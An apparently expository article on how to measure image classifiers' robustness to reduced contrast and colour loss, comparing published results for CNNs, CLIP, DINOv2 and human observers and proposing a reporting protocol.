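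A network may also have a low corruption error only because its clean accuracy is high. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore offer a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mean corruption error fell from 100 to 76.7, but the mean relative version rose from 100 to 105. ResNet-50 made fewer errors on damaged pictures mainly because it made fewer errors on all pictures.

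The invented networks show the same pattern. With B as the reference instead of AlexNet, A's corruption error over the four levels is 78, which is better than B's, but its relative corruption error is 124, which is worse.

Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any reference would do, even one that is always wrong. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) uses an always-wrong reference, which makes the score a plain average error rate. Readers can then compare scores directly across corruptions, but not with published scores that use AlexNet as the reference. With either reference, summing over the five strengths hides whether the network's accuracy fell steadily or collapsed at the highest strength.

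### Prediction agreement

Prediction agreement is the share of images whose predicted label stays the same after the edit. It does not require correct labels, so a user can measure it on unlabelled pictures from a new camera. But a network that gives every image the same label has perfect agreement, even if most of those labels are wrong.

Splitting the score by whether the original prediction was right makes it more informative. If the network loses its label mainly on pictures it had already got wrong, users lose little. The split also allows a simple check, because the two parts must combine to the overall figure:

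overall agreement = *a* × agreement on correct images + (1 − *a*) × agreement on wrong images

Here *a* is clean accuracy, which Mertens and colleagues reported as 0.566 for AlexNet. Under hue shifts, agreement was 0.528 on images AlexNet had classified correctly and 0.305 on those it had misclassified, which combine to 0.43, matching the published overall figure. Their figures for saturation, 0.855 and 0.253, combine to 0.59, but the published overall figure is 0.75. Either one of these numbers is wrong or they cover different images or strengths, so the saturation split may be unreliable.

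The number of labels also affects agreement. EmoNet, a version of AlexNet that sorts pictures into 20 emotions, kept its label under hue shifts slightly more often than AlexNet did with 1,000 labels. Mertens and colleagues suggest that with fewer labels, it may take a larger change to alter a picture's label.

Plain agreement also ignores confidence. If a network's confidence in "lemon" falls from 95% to 30% but the label stays the same, the prediction counts as unchanged. *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (2022) describes a score that gives 0 when the label changes and otherwise subtracts the change in confidence from 1, so this picture would score 0.35. The paper's own measure, which also uses confidence, tracked accuracy on unfamiliar data more closely than plain agreement did.

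Hendrycks and Dietterich measure how often a classifier's label changes from one frame to the next as a picture is gradually altered, and call this the flip probability. It can be small even when the final result is poor. If a picture fades in 30 steps and its label changes once and stays changed, the flip probability is only about 3%.

### Distance between embeddings

Many recent image models turn a picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers that other programs use to choose a label or estimate distances in the scene. A tester can measure how far the embedding moves when the picture changes, without choosing any labels.

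Liu and colleagues scale every embedding to length 1, so that each one is a point on a sphere of radius 1. They compare three measures, all running from 0 (no movement) to 1:

- The cosine measure takes the two embeddings furthest apart among all versions of a picture and computes (1 − cosine of the angle between them) / 2.
- The Euclidean measure is half the straight-line distance between the same two points. It always equals the square root of the cosine measure, so it adds no information.
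- DivergenceRadius is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all the versions, including the original.

For two embeddings 60° apart, the cosine measure is 0.25 and the other two are 0.5. For three embeddings spaced 120° apart around a circle, the cosine measure is only 0.75, while DivergenceRadius reaches its maximum of 1. Liu and colleagues prefer DivergenceRadius because it gives the worst score whenever the embeddings are spread evenly in all directions.

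Adding more strengths can increase DivergenceRadius but never reduce it, so a value is hard to interpret without knowing the range tested. In a JPEG test over a fixed range, five evenly spaced strengths came close to the final value, while it took about 20 randomly chosen ones to do the same.

Across nine kinds of change, the average DivergenceRadius rose with the loss of accuracy, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.94. But an embedding can stay nearly the same whatever the edit and still not help to identify the object. Retraining a model only to keep its embeddings stable reduced DivergenceRadius to 0.01, but it also reduced accuracy from about 68% to 0.16%, close to guessing among 1,000 labels.

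### Which images go into the test

Swingler's test used 590 ImageNet pictures, all taken from the training set and chosen because ResNet50 had labelled them correctly, and both choices affect the result.

If a tester uses only the pictures a network classifies correctly before they are changed, accuracy starts at 100% and can only stay there or fall. In the invented example near the start, the change made 6 of the 76 right answers wrong and 4 of the 24 wrong answers right. The network therefore keeps 97% (74/76) of its accuracy on all 100 pictures, but 92% (70/76) on the 76 alone. Selecting pictures this way makes the loss look larger, although 92% still looks better than the true accuracy of 74% on all 100 changed pictures.

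The selection also makes it harder to compare networks. Swingler tested two other networks on the same pictures, which excluded any that only those networks could recognise. The pictures also included some that ResNet50 had only just got right, and a small edit can easily make it get those wrong.

Testing on training images probably makes a network look more tolerant of low contrast and weak colour than it would be on new images. Training fitted the network's weights to those images, so it tends to label them with more confidence than new ones, and changing the label takes a stronger edit. Validation images are closer to those the network will classify in use.

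**Broad and fine labels.** Shen and colleagues grouped the networks' 1,000 labels into 16 everyday categories so that they could compare networks with people, who can't easily choose among so many labels in a quick test. This makes the task easier, because confusing a beagle with another breed of dog no longer counts as an error. Suppose that at low contrast a network names the right breed for 50 of 100 dogs, names a wrong breed for 35 and labels 15 as something other than a dog. Its accuracy is 50% with fine labels and 85% with broad ones. A high score on 16 categories therefore doesn't show that a network can still tell similar species apart in poor light.

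**Results by class.** An average over all classes can also mislead. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) tested a small CNN on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Its accuracy was 93.7% on clean images and 75.0% at reduced contrast. Losses under different kinds of damage were uneven across classes, and dogs became the weakest class under most of them. Under noise, frogs had by far the highest accuracy because the network labelled many pictures from other classes as frogs. A table of accuracy by class would make frogs look easy to recognise, so it should also list the wrong labels the network gave.

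### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and another set of similar pictures would give a slightly different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for the uncertainty. If *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of independent images, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. At 80% accuracy this gives:

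| Images | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 590 | ±3.2 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.8 points |
| 50,000 | ±0.35 points |

For a single ImageNet class, which has 50 validation images, the formula gives a margin of about ±11 points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this approximation for samples smaller than a few hundred. Wilson's formula is a common alternative for small samples, and for a class with 40 of 50 images correct it gives an interval from 67% to 89%. A ten-point difference between two classes may therefore be due to chance.

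The five versions of one photograph tend to succeed or fail together, so testing 590 photographs at five strengths does not give 2,950 independent images. Miller found that ignoring such groups in language tests could make the standard error appear to be a third of its correct size. Repeating the test doesn't show how the network would do on other pictures either, because a contrast edit and a fixed CNN normally give the same answers each time.

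**Paired comparison.** Clean and altered accuracy should come from the same images. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to an exam, where a ten-point gap between two students means more if both answered the same questions, because neither can have had easier ones.

Suppose a network labels 472 of 590 clean pictures correctly. Lowering the contrast makes 30 of these labels wrong and 6 others right, which leaves 448 correct, a drop of 4.1 percentage points. If the clean and altered scores had come from two separate sets of 590 pictures, the 95% interval for the drop would be ±4.7 points, and the drop could be due to chance. When both scores come from the same pictures, only the 36 pictures whose result changed add uncertainty. If *b* of *n* pictures turn wrong and *c* turn right, the standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*. This narrows the interval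 to ±2.0 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The same method works for comparing two networks on the same pictures.

### What to report

A short protocol covers most of these problems:

1. Test enough strengths to follow accuracy from the clean score down to failure, close to guessing. For saturation, go all the way to greyscale even if accuracy stays high.
2. Publish the full curve, including the weakest and strongest levels, beside any average. State which strengths the average covers and how it weights them.
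3. Put clean accuracy beside every result, measured on the same images with the same set of labels, and give the accuracy expected from guessing.
4. Choose the images without looking at the networks' answers, and don't use training images. Report how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, with a 95% interval for the drop.
5. Give results by class, with the most common wrong labels.
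6. Write out the exact formula for the edit and the score, including the grey used for blending, any rounding and the software version.
7. Name the exact model weights. "ResNet-50" is not enough, since Hendrycks and Dietterich's copy had a clean accuracy of 76.1% and the one Mertens and colleagues used had 80.3%.
8. Publish the prediction for each image where possible, so that others can calculate a different score. Mertens and colleagues put their retrained networks and analysis files online.

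## What to expect from a contrast test

Most classifiers keep nearly all of their accuracy when images lose half their contrast. The level at which they fail varies widely, and two CNNs with similar accuracy on clean images can differ by more than 40 percentage points on the same low-contrast images. Newer models seem to tolerate lower contrast than many older ones, but the most direct test of them covers only mild reductions.

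### How accuracy falls with contrast

The curves that Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner published in 2019 are a good starting point because they run from full contrast almost to a blank image. The team tested thirteen CNNs, with the weights their developers had released, on the ImageNet validation images at contrast levels of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.01. All thirteen kept their accuracy at 0.75 and performed at chance level at 0.01. Between those levels, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, lost accuracy fastest, followed by VGG16 and VGG19. The other nine did very well down to 0.3.

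The paper gives exact top-1 accuracies for five of the networks. The last column below is an estimate by linear interpolation between the measured points.

| Network | Level 1 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Level at which half of clean accuracy remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 77% | 77% | 74% | 49% | 0% | 0.04 |
| NASNetMobile | 73% | 73% | 66% | 27% | 0% | 0.07 |
| VGG16 | 70% | 69% | 53% | 15% | 1% | 0.10 |
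| ResNet50 | 74% | 69% | 40% | 7% | 0% | 0.14 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71% | 68% | 38% | 5% | 0% | 0.14 |

Accuracy on unaltered images is a poor guide to how well a model tolerates low contrast. InceptionV3 and ResNet50 are 3 points apart on unaltered images, but 34 points apart at a contrast level of 0.15 and 42 at 0.05. VGG16 has the lowest accuracy of the five on unaltered images, yet at 0.15 it is 13 points ahead of ResNet50. Size doesn't explain the differences either. MobileNetV2 and NASNetMobile each have around five million weights, but they score 38% and 66% at 0.15. When the team trained three of the designs from scratch under identical conditions, their curves were similar, so much of the gap probably comes from how the developers trained the released versions.

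The same decline looks milder in top-5 accuracy. At 0.15, ResNet50 keeps 54% of its clean top-1 accuracy but 71% of its clean top-5 accuracy. In the paper, InceptionV3 has a top-1 accuracy of 0% at 0.01 but a top-5 accuracy of 17%, where guessing would give 0.5%. When ResNet50 has the same top-5 accuracy, at 0.05, its top-1 accuracy is 7%, so one of the two InceptionV3 figures may be a misprint.

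### Why four earlier networks looked resilient

Three years earlier, Dodge and Karam had reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested four CNNs: a version of AlexNet, the similar VGG-CNN-S, the deeper VGG-16, and GoogLeNet, which has far fewer weights than the others. They used 10,000 ImageNet validation images, ten from each category, and blended each with grey in steps of 0.1, from full contrast to a blank picture. Separately, they applied blur, noise and two kinds of compression.

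In Dodge and Karam's tests, even moderate blur lowered accuracy sharply. With strong noise (a standard deviation of 90 on the 0–255 scale), average accuracy fell below 20%, although people could still recognise the pictures easily. Dodge and Karam reported that the networks "show resiliency" to reduced contrast, with VGG-16 the most robust. They used the stronger phrase "surprisingly resilient" only for compression. In their opening example, a network recognised a Persian cat at low contrast, but classified it as a toy poodle after some blurring and as a chow-chow after some noise.

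They published the contrast results as curves, without exact figures, and the spacing of the levels affects how the curves look. Six of the ten levels above zero are 0.5 or higher, where none of the five networks in the table above lost more than 5 points. Only 0.2 and 0.1 fall in the steep part of the decline for a network like ResNet50. The next level down is zero, a blank picture on which any network has to guess. A curve drawn from these levels looks flat for most of its length, even if the network fails completely at 0.05.

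A network can also lose confidence gradually while its top prediction stays the same. Dodge and Karam printed several test images with each network's confidence in the correct label, which fell as they reduced contrast or degraded the image in other ways. A program that acts only on confident predictions could therefore stop working long before the top prediction changes.

Both studies tested VGG-16. It was the most robust network in the 2016 study, and in 2019 it scored 53% at a contrast level of 0.15 and 15% at 0.05. The weights came from different software libraries, so the two tests may not match exactly, but the results are compatible. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner cited the 2016 curves as evidence that networks perform worse at low contrast, at a level of about 0.2. The two teams agreed on the shape of the curve but described different parts of it.

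### ImageNet-C tests only the lower part of the curve

The contrast test in ImageNet-C leaves out mild reductions in contrast. In YAMLE's adapted copy of the benchmark's code, the five strengths for full-size pictures are contrast levels of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. An average over these levels mostly measures how a network performs on pictures that look faint to a person.

As calculated earlier, the corruption error of 71 that Hendrycks and Dietterich give ResNet-50 for contrast means an average error of about 61%, and so an average accuracy of about 39%. The same calculation works for the other networks in their paper:

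| Network | Clean accuracy | Corruption error, contrast | Average accuracy at the five contrast levels | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 100 | 15% | 26% |
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 80 | 32% | 44% |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 74.2% | 74 | 37% | 50% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 78 | 33% | 48% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 71 | 39% | 52% |

None of these networks keeps much more than half of its clean accuracy. ResNet-50 did somewhat better on the contrast test than AlexNet, which came out a few years earlier, in 2012. It lost about 37 points, compared with about 42 for AlexNet, even though it started with higher clean accuracy. But ResNet-50 lost more points than AlexNet on ten of the other fourteen corruptions.

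The result for ResNet-50 fits the 2019 curve well. Linear interpolation between the curve's measured points gives an average of about 38% over the five ImageNet-C levels, compared with the 39% calculated from the benchmark. The two teams used different copies of the network and blended towards different greys, so part of the close match may be luck.

The 2019 curve for VGG16 gives an average of about 46% at these levels, and the curve for VGG19 was similar. On ImageNet-C, however, VGG19 scored 32%. VGG networks did better than ResNet-50 in one study and worse in the other. Different weights, different input rescaling or the different blend target could each explain this. A ranking of networks from one contrast test may therefore not hold in another.

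ImageNet-C also gives a different picture of contrast and blur. Converting all of ResNet-50's scores in the same way gives these average errors:

| Corruption | ResNet-50's average error |
|---|---|
| Impulse noise (random coloured specks) | 77% |
| Gaussian noise | 71% |
| Defocus blur | 62% |
| Motion blur | 61% |
| Contrast | 61% |
| JPEG compression | 47% |
| Brightness | 32% |

At these strengths, lower contrast does as much harm as two of the four kinds of blur. Dodge and Karam's finding that lower contrast is much less harmful than blur holds for the strengths they chose. There is no common unit for comparing a blur of 3 pixels with a contrast level of 0.2, so any claim that networks handle one better than the other depends on the strengths tested.

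### People and CNNs on the same pictures

An image at a contrast level of 0.05 is hard for people too, so it isn't obvious how much to expect of a network. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues tested people and three CNNs (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16) on the same task. They converted ImageNet pictures to greyscale, which kept loss of colour from affecting the contrast results. They then blended the pictures with mid-grey to give contrast levels of 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01.

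Each human trial lasted 2.2 seconds. A small square appeared in the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds, then the picture for 200, then a pattern of noise for another 200. The person then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as dog, bottle or truck. The short exposure and the noise pattern were meant to limit feedback between areas of the brain, because the networks process a picture in a single forward pass. Each person saw 1,280 pictures in a session, 160 at each level, and never saw the same picture twice. For the networks, the team took the most probable label within the 16 categories as the answer.

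At full contrast, people, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet all scored between 91% and 94%, and AlexNet scored 84%. As contrast fell, AlexNet and GoogLeNet lost accuracy faster than people did, while VGG-16 kept up with them. At a contrast of 0.01, people, AlexNet and GoogLeNet were close to 6.25%, the chance level for 16 categories, but VGG-16 got 17.5% right. That score comes from 1,120 pictures, so sampling error can't explain the gap above chance. VGG-16 was still using some information about the objects, though each picture had only about four shades of grey left.

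The networks' mistakes also differed from people's. When people could hardly see the object, they spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories, while all three networks increasingly gave the same few answers. A network that fails this way in use would often falsely report a few objects and almost never the others.

**File format.** VGG-16's lead over people at the lowest contrast levels depended on how the team saved the pictures. They first used JPEG, then repeated the test with PNG, which adds no compression errors. Three of the five original participants came back about six months later to see the same images in the new format. PNG raised average accuracy over the eight contrast levels by 1.6 points for AlexNet, 3.3 for GoogLeNet, 8.8 for VGG-16 and 2.7 for people. The benefit was greatest at low contrast, so VGG-16's scores there must have risen by more than its 8.8-point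 average.

Greyscale conversion and noise gave almost the same results in both formats, so JPEG compression mainly affects contrast tests. It may lower scores on ImageNet-C, whose pictures are lightly compressed JPEGs.

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) extended the comparison to twelve kinds of change and 82,880 human trials. The networks were GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. People did better than the networks "by a small margin" at low contrast, and by more under blur and uniform noise. The team also scored the networks differently, by adding up the probabilities of all the labels in each category. This probably helps a network that splits its probability among several breeds of dog. If it gives three breeds 15% each and a cat 20%, the earlier method returns "cat" and the later one returns "dog".

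Contrast is one of the changes on which CNNs from this period came closest to human performance. The human results aren't a fixed standard, though, because people would probably have done better with more than 200 milliseconds to look, and whether people or CNNs did better depended on the network and the file format.

### Low contrast with noise

Pictures taken in poor light usually have both low contrast and noise. Geirhos and colleagues tested this combination in the 2017 study. In their noise experiment, they first reduced every picture to a contrast level of 0.3, which leaves it a range of at most about 77 steps out of 255. They then changed each pixel by a random amount of up to 10% of the full scale, or about 26 steps.

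| | Full contrast | Level 0.3 | Level 0.3 with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 84% | 70% | 19% |
| GoogLeNet | 91–94% | 82% | 34% |
| VGG-16 | 91–94% | 90% | 44% |
| People | 91–94% | 81% | 75% |

The first column comes from the contrast experiment and the other two from the noise experiment, so small differences between the first two columns may not be due to contrast. Participants in the noise experiment saw easy and very noisy pictures in random order, which may have lowered their scores on the easy ones.

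The effect of the noise is far too large for this to explain. VGG-16 did better than people at a level of 0.3, but with noise added it was 31 points behind them. Someone who tested it only with a contrast edit would expect it to work well in dim light. Uniform noise differs from camera sensor noise, so the loss in real photographs may be larger or smaller. Even so, a tester whose pictures will come from dark places should add noise to the low-contrast images.

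### Newer models

Contrast tolerance had already improved by 2021. *The Many Faces* (Hendrycks, 2021) includes results for a ResNet-50 first trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the usual 1,000 categories come. This extra training lowered the corruption error for contrast from 71 to 53, equivalent to a rise in average accuracy from about 39% to about 55%. Clean accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, so the usual benchmark barely reflected the improvement in contrast tolerance.

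Many recent classifiers are built on large general-purpose models. A common design is the Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts a picture into square patches and relates all the patches to each other, instead of sliding small filters over the picture. In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested two classifiers of this kind on ImageNet and Food101, a collection of photographs of 101 dishes. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, chooses the category name that best fits the picture. Meta's DINOv2 ViT-g/14, trained on 142 million unlabelled images, had a simple classifier added on top.

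The table shows how many percentage points the classifiers lost on average under six of the nine changes tested:

| Change | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Brightness | 2.1 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.4 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| JPEG compression | 3.3 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Defocus blur | 8.3 | 4.4 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
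| Glass blur | 9.4 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 6.8 |

Contrast did the least harm of the nine changes in every column. But DINOv2 lost more than ten times as much on dishes as on ImageNet, so a result on ImageNet may not carry over to a more specialised task. DINOv2 was also used to estimate distances in indoor scenes, where the contrast change left the average error at 0.35.

The design of the network seems to matter as well as the training data. Liu and colleagues compared OpenAI's CLIP ViTs with its CLIP ResNets of roughly similar size, and the ViTs' embeddings moved less for every change, including contrast. Model size had no consistent effect. The larger CLIP models were generally less stable than the smaller ones, but the larger DINOv2 model was more stable than the smaller one.

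These contrast levels ran only from 0.3 to 0.7. Results from other tests suggest that newer models also have an advantage over ResNet-50 when the change is harder for it. *Technical note on* (2026), a study of adapting finished models to altered pictures, includes results on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the benchmark with tiny pictures in ten classes. According to the code in YAMLE, the second and third strengths are contrast levels of 0.5 and 0.4 at this size. Without any adaptation, the models scored as follows:

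| Model | Second strength | Third strength | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.1% | 55.7% | 10.4 points |
| DINOv3 ViT-S/16 | 76.9% | 74.2% | 2.7 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 86.9% | 85.0% | 1.9 points |

The same small step down in contrast cost ResNet-50 about four to five times as much as the other two.

The evidence about lower levels is weaker. In the *SwordBench* experiments, only Gaussian noise and shot noise (noise from counting photons) consistently reduced accuracy across models at the fourth ImageNet-C strength. For contrast, that strength is a level of 0.1, at which ResNet50 had already lost most of its accuracy. The check involved only two visual concepts, so contrast could still reduce accuracy considerably over all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

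*DINOv3* (2025) reports the best overall ImageNet-C score among the models it compares. That score combines all the corruption types, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from contrast.

### One curve, several verdicts

The table compares three published tests on the same network to show how much the choice of levels matters. Each figure is the average loss over the levels that one team used, taken from Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner's 2019 curves with straight lines filling the gaps. The average for Dodge and Karam's test excludes its blank picture.

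| Levels averaged | Loss for ResNet50 | Loss for InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 (Liu and colleagues) | 9 points | 0.5 points |
| 0.1 to 0.9 (Dodge and Karam) | 14 points | 2 points |
| 0.05 to 0.4 (ImageNet-C) | 36 points | 10 points |

With the same weights and images, ResNet50 could pass as fairly tolerant in the first test but would clearly fail the third. One report can therefore use "robust" and another "deteriorates" for the same curve. The different words can also reflect differences between networks, since InceptionV3 loses about as much in the hardest test as ResNet50 does in the mildest.

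CLIP's loss of 1.1 points and DINOv2's loss of 0.2 are much smaller than the first row's estimate for ResNet50, but by the same estimates InceptionV3, a CNN from the mid-2010s, would have lost about half a point. Levels between 0.3 and 0.7 are therefore too mild to show whether a newer model tolerates low contrast better than the best of the older CNNs.

CNNs of the ResNet50 type reach their limit at a contrast level between 0.5 and 0.15, and they lose half of their accuracy by about 0.14. The most tolerant older CNNs reach theirs at about 0.15, and their accuracy then falls quickly. The limit for CLIP and DINOv2 is somewhere below 0.3, and levels such as 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 are the most useful for finding it.

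## What to expect from a desaturation test

Most ImageNet classifiers lost almost no accuracy when colours were slightly faded. When colour was removed completely, the CNNs of 2012 to 2021 lost between about 6% and 43% of their clean accuracy, and small networks trained to identify bird or flower species misclassified most pictures. Averaging accuracy over many strengths of desaturation hides much of this loss.

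### How an average hides the greyscale result

In 2023, Mertens and colleagues tested five CNNs on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They varied the colour gain from 0 (greyscale) to 2 (colours twice as strong) in steps of 0.05. In a separate test, they shifted the hue around the colour wheel in steps of 10°. Across all strengths and networks, saturation changes reduced accuracy by an average of 4.0% of its clean value, and hue shifts reduced it by 22.3%.

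| Network | Clean accuracy | Mean accuracy, saturation changed | Relative loss | Mean accuracy, hue shifted | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 50.5% | 10.8% | 33.1% | 41.5% |
| VGG16 | 71.6% | 68.8% | 3.9% | 55.2% | 22.9% |
| ResNet18 | 69.7% | 66.8% | 4.2% | 54.8% | 21.4% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.1% | 76.2% | 1.2% | 66.1% | 14.3% |
| ResNet50 | 80.3% | 79.8% | 0.6% | 71.3% | 11.3% |

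At full greyscale, AlexNet lost 40.2% of its clean accuracy, falling to about 34%, and VGG16 lost 18.8%, falling to about 58%. These losses are roughly four and five times the averages in the table.

The averages cover 40 altered versions of each picture, only one of which is greyscale. Half have stronger colour than the original. Nearly half have a gain between 0.5 and 1.5, and in that range AlexNet scored 55.0%, less than two points below its accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

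The large gap between saturation and hue also comes mostly from the averaging. AlexNet lost 40.2% in greyscale and an average of 41.5% under hue shifts, and VGG16 lost 18.8% and 22.9%, so both networks depend heavily on colour.

Mertens and colleagues did not publish a greyscale result for ResNet50, but we can estimate the largest possible drop in accuracy from their table. The network's 40 accuracies had a standard deviation of about 0.01, so none of them can be far from the mean. Greyscale therefore lowered ResNet50's accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points.

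Flachot and Gegenfurtner had earlier reported an average greyscale loss of 25% for AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19, close to the 25.5% that Mertens and colleagues measured for the same three designs. For AlexNet alone, though, the earlier loss was 33%, lower than the 40.2% that Mertens and colleagues found. The two teams used copies of the network from different software libraries, which may explain the difference.

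The networks rank similarly on prediction agreement and accuracy. Averaged over all colour gains, the predicted label stayed the same for 95.0% of images with ResNet50, 94.6% with DenseNet161, 88.3% with VGG16, 87.4% with ResNet18 and 74.6% with AlexNet. When a saturation change did alter AlexNet's label, the new label had on average been about the 13th most probable for the original image, compared with about the 60th after a hue shift. A saturation change therefore tends to switch the prediction to a label that was already fairly probable, while a hue shift can switch it to a much less probable one.

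As the hue shift increased, accuracy fell fastest over the first 30° and levelled off at about 80°. A shift of 30° is enough to turn yellow into orange or yellowish green. Over the first 30°, AlexNet averaged 50.1% accuracy and ResNet50 78.2%.

### Greyscale accuracy by network

De and Pedersen published greyscale accuracies for many more networks in 2021. After leaving out the images that were already grey, they set the HSV saturation to zero in 49,101 ImageNet validation images.

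| Network | Clean accuracy | Greyscale accuracy | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7% | 32.6% | 24.1 | 43% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9% | 56.4% | 15.5 | 22% |
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 57.3% | 15.1 | 21% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 58.9% | 10.9 | 16% |
| DenseNet | 77.1% | 66.1% | 11.0 | 14% |
| ResNet | 78.3% | 67.4% | 10.9 | 14% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.8% | 66.5% | 10.3 | 13% |
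| EfficientNetV2-L | 85.4% | 79.6% | 5.8 | 7% |
| NFNet-F5 | 85.6% | 80.8% | 4.8 | 6% |

Networks that were more accurate in colour mostly lost less accuracy in greyscale, in both percentage points and relative terms. GoogLeNet was one exception, as it was less accurate than VGG19 in colour but more accurate in greyscale. With reduced contrast, by comparison, clean accuracy was a poor guide to tolerance. Newer networks also had newer training recipes, so it's unclear from the table whether design or training reduced the loss.

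The losses here are slightly larger than in the greyscale blends of Mertens and colleagues. AlexNet lost 43%, compared with 40.2% in their test, and VGG19 lost 21%, compared with about 17.5% inferred from their three-network average. Leaving out the grey pictures explains little of the difference, because they make up less than 2% of the validation set. The side effects of HSV desaturation may explain the rest.

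De and Pedersen also tested weaker forms of colour loss:

- **Newspaper colours.** Limiting pictures to the range of colours that newspaper printing can reproduce cost the ResNet 6.7 points and AlexNet 18.3. For AlexNet, that is about three quarters of the loss from greyscale, although the pictures still had colour. The conversion may also have lowered their contrast.
- **Fewer colours.** Reducing each picture to 64 colours cost the ResNet 1.8 points and AlexNet 2.0.
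- **Colour noise.** Random noise in the colour channels, with the brightness channel left alone, cost the ResNet 1.5 points and AlexNet 2.1.

### Fading to grey, black and white

In 2022, Swingler applied 14 edits, each in 30 steps, to 590 pictures that ResNet50 had classified correctly. Fading to grey was among the least harmful. After the last step, when about 4% of the saturation remained, ResNet50, EfficientNetB0 and InceptionV3 each still classified around 80% of the pictures correctly.

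Most of the other edits brought accuracy down to half. The table gives the amount of damage at which that happened.

| Edit | ResNet50 | EfficientNetB0 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fade to black: mean pixel value, from 151 | 18 | 31 | 8 |
| Fade to white: mean pixel value, from 151 | 250 | 253 | 253 |
| White fog: mean pixel value, from 151 | 187 | 190 | 225 |
| Fewer colours: number left | 151 | 8 | 85 |
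| Thin black lines | 6 | 10 | 13 |
| Thin white lines | 7 | 12 | 14 |
| Small black boxes | 90 | 224 | 176 |
| Blur of the whole picture: passes | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Small blurred boxes | 1,792 | 896 | 5,824 |
| Pixels given random colours | 8% | 16% | 24% |
| Pixels swapped with a neighbour | 56% | 56% | 78% |
| Pixels swapped at random | 9% | 13% | 22% |
| Steps of an adversarial attack | 1 | 4 or 5 | 22 |

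EfficientNetB0 still scored 55% on images reduced to eight colours, the strongest level of that edit. Swingler also tested JPEG compression but lists the JPEG thresholds as numbers of colours, which don't match the compression settings described.

The number of changed pixels is a poor guide to how much a change harms a classifier's accuracy. Removing almost all the colour changes every coloured pixel, but it caused ResNet50 to misclassify only about a fifth of the pictures. The 90 black boxes covered just 3% of the pixels and caused it to misclassify half of them.

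The fade-to-black test multiplied every pixel value by 0.9 at each step, which is the same as blending the picture with black. ResNet50 fell to half when the mean pixel value had dropped from 151 to 18, equivalent to a contrast level of about 0.12. For InceptionV3 the level was about 0.05. On Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner's contrast curves, the same points are at about 0.14 and 0.04. The close match is surprising, since they blended pictures with mid-grey and used validation images. Darkening itself seems to have done these two networks little extra harm, though differences between the tests could have cancelled out.

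In the fade-to-white test, each step multiplied the pixel values by 1.1 and capped them at 255. When the mean reached 250, most of the picture was plain white and only its darkest parts still had any detail, but ResNet50 still recognised half of the objects. An overexposed photograph can lose its bright areas and keep a usable outline if the object has dark parts.

White fog was more harmful than the even fade at the same overall brightness. It lightened a random fifth of the pixels at each step, so neighbouring pixels no longer matched and the fog acted partly as noise. ResNet50 fell to half at a mean brightness of 187 under fog, compared with 250 under the even fade.

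### Why reported losses differ

Published accuracy losses from converting ImageNet pictures to greyscale range from about 3 to 24 percentage points. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues found one of the largest in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (2017), where greyscale raised the top-1 error of VGG-M, a CNN with five convolutional layers, from 27.5% to 51.1%. The smallest comes from the 2017 comparison of people and networks by Geirhos and colleagues, in which three CNNs lost an average of 4.8 points.

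| Test | Network | Labels | Images | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafegas and colleagues | VGG-M | 1,000 | ImageNet subset | 23.6 |
| Mertens and colleagues | AlexNet | 1,000 | Validation | about 23 |
| Geirhos and colleagues | AlexNet | 16 | Training | 7.7 |
| De and Pedersen | GoogLeNet | 1,000 | Validation | 10.9 |
| Geirhos and colleagues | GoogLeNet | 16 | Training | 2.9 |
| Swingler | Three CNNs | 1,000 | Training, chosen | about 20 |

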